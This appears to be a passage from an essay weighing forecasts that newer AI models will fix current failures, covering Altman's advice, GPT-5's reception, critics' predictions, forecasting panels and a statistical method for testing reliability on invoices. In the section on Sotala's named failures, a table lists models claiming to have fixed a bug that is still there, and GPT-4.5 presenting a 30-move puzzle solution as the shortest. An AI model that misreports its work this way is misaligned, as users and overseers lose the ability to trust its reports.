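Altman turned the forecast into business advice on the podcast 20VC in April 2024. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*, he said that 95 percent of startups should plan for models that improve greatly with each release. He also said that if GPT-5 was as big a step as GPT-4 had been, OpenAI would "steamroll" companies that had built only on GPT-4. According to a listener's summary of a second interview, 20VC's *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements* (2024), he advised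 against building a company that patches a current shortcoming, because OpenAI intends to fix those shortcomings with each generation.

The size of the step depends on the measure. These scores come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*:

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
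| SWE-bench Verified (real software tasks) | not given | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| 50 percent time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained 26 points over GPT-4, compared with 67 points in the previous step. GPT-4 had left only 33 percent of the problems unsolved, so another 67-point gain was impossible. GPT-5 solved 80 percent of the remaining problems.

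The time horizon has no such ceiling. Epoch AI calculates that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second step was smaller but took five months less, so the horizon doubled about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and slightly faster afterwards. By METR's later figures, the second step was 49- to 61-fold, depending on how much METR's correction lowered GPT-5's value. Altman's forecast about the size of the step was therefore roughly right, at least for software tasks.

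### How people received GPT-5

Many people nevertheless saw GPT-5 as a failure. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the response the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, though it also describes the model as clearly better at programming and writing. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and other older models without warning, and some users were attached to them. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router that chooses between GPT-5's fast and slow models also failed at launch. Altman admitted that the company had "screwed some things up in the rollout".

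OpenAI also raised expectations at the launch of GPT-5, when Altman compared the model to a "PhD-level expert in any topic", according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases, on tasks from more than 40 occupations.

*New Scientist* concluded that AI progress was slowing down, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". *Obsolete* objected that such articles compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had been compared with much older technology. For example, Wildeford's *GPT-5* noted that the model did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

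On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 3 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Both comparisons are valid, but a company waiting for "the next model" in the summer of 2025 got only the 3-point improvement. OpenAI and its rivals had already delivered most of the 24-point gain in earlier models.

The articles about a wall were wrong about what came next. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, with no sign of stopping after GPT-5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, only a few months after the articles. The developer Simon Willison (2026) described them as a point at which many harder programming problems suddenly became solvable.

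Altman's forecast about made-up facts has a more mixed record. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than o1 on questions about people, GPT-5 invented fewer citations, and GPT-5.5 still guessed at most questions it couldn't answer. The best models now rarely invent citations, but that took about two and a half years from the interview.

Altman's business advice holds for only some shortcomings. A tool that a startup sold in 2024 to catch invented references would be much less useful now, at least to users of the best models. But a tool for combining requests spread over several messages would still have customers, because models from GPT-5 onward lose almost as much accuracy as earlier ones did when requests are split this way. Altman also had an interest in giving this advice, since OpenAI benefits when startups build on its future models.

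### Claims that progress would stop

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, the year before GPT-4 came out, and restated the argument in 2025. But the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising, whereas a wall in average capability would have flattened it. According to Epoch AI, the score's growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024.

A weaker version of the claim, that bigger models alone would not be enough, has held up better. Progress was slower for models without reasoning, at only 6 points a year by Epoch's figure, and the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Anyone who made this weaker prediction in 2022 could claim some credit, unlike those who predicted that developers would find no way round the problem.

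*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) made more specific predictions. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4, and the pattern to continue with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. He expected "meaningless benchmark jumps" but no change in what models were good for. He also predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in some fixed settings, but that they would fail outside them.

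Ruthenis dismissed benchmark gains in advance, so another high score can't refute him, and paid work is a fairer test. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, and many of the index's projects can't easily be checked automatically. This is strong evidence against his view that the gains would be subtle. He also wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. That fairly described most models on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but not GPT-6 Astra in September.

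He was closer on other points. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, although he allowed that it might take years. Epoch added the hardest tier after he wrote, and models had solved nearly all of it by September 2026. He also predicted that AI systems would remain tools rather than replace whole workers, which fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee. That forecast extends into the 2030s, though, so it is too early to judge.

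Ruthenis also expected reports of AI models making discoveries by themselves to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. A year later, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth is hard to dismiss as a promoter of AI, since he added that he would have to revise his opinions about it. But one success doesn't show how often models fail at such problems, because few people announce the failures.

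### Named failures, and which have gone

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) listed failures that readers could check for themselves. In one example, Sotala asked for the smallest number of moves between two arrangements of a sliding puzzle, which had six named tiles and three empty squares on a 3 × 3 grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved tiles into occupied squares and lost track of others, and four other models moved tiles diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 presented its 30-move solution as the shortest.

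The right answer is 15. Each move shifts one tile by one square, and the six tiles are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, so no solution can take fewer than 15 moves. An online solver found one with exactly 15.

Readers retested some of the failures in the comments, and other researchers have since tested similar tasks:

| Failure in Sotala's post | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | o1, o3 and o4-mini-high found the answer, at least two of them by writing a search program; Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 23 |
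| Losing repeatedly at tic-tac-toe | GPT-5 without reasoning still lost; with reasoning it blocked the first trap and won the game |
| Asking several questions when told to ask one | GPT-4.5 followed the instruction in one brief test |
| Claiming to have fixed a bug that is still there | No retest of the same cases |
| Forgetting details of a story, such as a character's age | No retest of the same cases |

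Most of these retests were a single attempt by one person, so they are weak evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini, released the day after Sotala's post, solved the sliding puzzle, but so did o1, which was already several months old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself found the 15-move solution by writing and running code, once Sotala had first asked it which algorithm would suit such a problem. The models he tested had therefore failed partly because they didn't choose the right tool.

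Without tools, the weakness lasted longer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a similar game with eight tiles and one empty square. Even when given every valid move and asked only to pick the best one, no model solved any puzzle. The models went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to the goal. So whether the sliding-puzzle failure "has gone" depends on whether the user's product lets the model run code.

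Sotala also quoted people with private collections of simple puzzles that every model had failed. SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks, is a reasonable substitute for those collections. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that some models had roughly reached human level on it for the first time, and that models had scored half as well a year and a half earlier. He warns that developers can optimise models for such tests in ways that don't carry over to other tasks.

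### Would fixing the examples prove anything?

Sotala wrote in advance that success on all his examples would not change his mind "at all", because developers could read the post and train models on exactly those tasks. He was worried because models trained on so much else could not already do them, which suggested that they would also fail at other new problems.

He is right that a published example loses most of its value as a test. But he also wrote in a comment that he expected models to go on showing "puzzling deficiencies" in tasks they had not been trained on, and that prediction is almost impossible to get wrong. People have them too. One commenter pointed out that students often fail to recognise a puzzle they have learned to solve once its names and appearance change. If any new mistake confirms the theory and no success counts against it, the theory is no use for forecasting.

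Another commenter observed that critics, especially Marcus, keep presenting some failure as proof of a basic limit, and the next models then overcome it. Sotala replied that the opposite forecast has an equally bad record, since people also keep predicting that the next model will be free of such failures. Both are right about the history, because particular failures often disappear and users then find others.

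Sotala said he would change his mind if larger models went back to improving at generalisation at the earlier rate. He had been about 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. After a reader argued that longer reasoning might correct such mistakes, he reasoned that a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail, and he publicly lowered his confidence to 30 percent at most.

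To test this fairly, independent testers could design several kinds of task each year that no developer has seen, check that ordinary people can do them, and give them once to the newest models and to models from earlier years. They would have to choose the tasks before testing any model, because a tester who searches until something fails will always find a failure. If Sotala is right, scores on new tasks will stay low while scores on last year's tasks climb, but if models are learning to generalise, both will rise. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50 percent, which supports Sotala. The later scores near 100 percent don't count, because by then developers had had months to study the format.

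### Forecasting panels

Panels and detailed scenarios at least give numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, found that its median expert had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The median expert predicted a score of 14 percent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of difficult programming problems, and models have reached 33 percent on one of its problem sets. Scores on other sets may be lower, so the size of the error is uncertain.

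*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, erred in the opposite direction. Its team later graded the predictions and concluded that they had been too fast. Someone who had read both the scenario and the experts' median forecast, which was too slow, would have had a sensible range. But neither forecast concerned a specific failure in a specific product. A panel can correctly predict the average score on a benchmark without telling a business whether the next model will solve its particular problem.

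### Making "the next model will fix it" testable

None of Altman's, Marcus's or Sotala's statements gives a failure rate. A forecast that a company could act on must include the task, today's failure rate, the rate the company needs, the trend so far and a date.

Suppose a company uses a model to read the amount due from suppliers' invoices, and needs an error rate below 1 percent before it can stop checking the results. On 300 invoices, the last three releases got 16, 8 and 4 percent wrong. If the error rate keeps halving, the next three releases will get 2, 1 and 0.5 percent wrong. The next release would still make too many errors, but the third would be good enough, and with a release every four months it would arrive in a year.

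The trend covers only three releases, and the latest failure rate is uncertain. Twelve errors in 300 invoices are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 7 percent.

When a new model arrives, the company has to decide whether the model meets the target. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent at n = 299, so about 300 independent trials must all succeed for the company to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 trials.

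| True failure rate | Chance of 300 successes in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 4% | almost 0% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The test is so strict that a model that fails on 0.5 percent of invoices will usually not pass, even though it meets the target. A company that needs to avoid rejecting good models should therefore run more trials and allow a few errors. Twenty successes in a demonstration are weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a 10 percent failure rate would still get all twenty right 12 percent of the time.

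The trials must also be independent and resemble the real work. Models tend to repeat their mistakes on the same input, so running 30 invoices ten times each is closer to 30 trials than to 300. Thirty successes rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. The invoices should be a random sample of recent ones that nobody has used to adjust the prompt, and the model should have the same tools and settings as in the finished product.

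Finally, the company should check that the new model still handles the cases the old one got right, since an upgrade can fix some cases and break others. It can give the new model 300 invoices that the old model read correctly every time in repeated runs. If the new model reads all of them correctly, the company can be 95 percent confident that the upgrade has broken fewer than 1 percent of such cases. If it gets one wrong, repeated runs of that invoice will show whether the error is a real regression.
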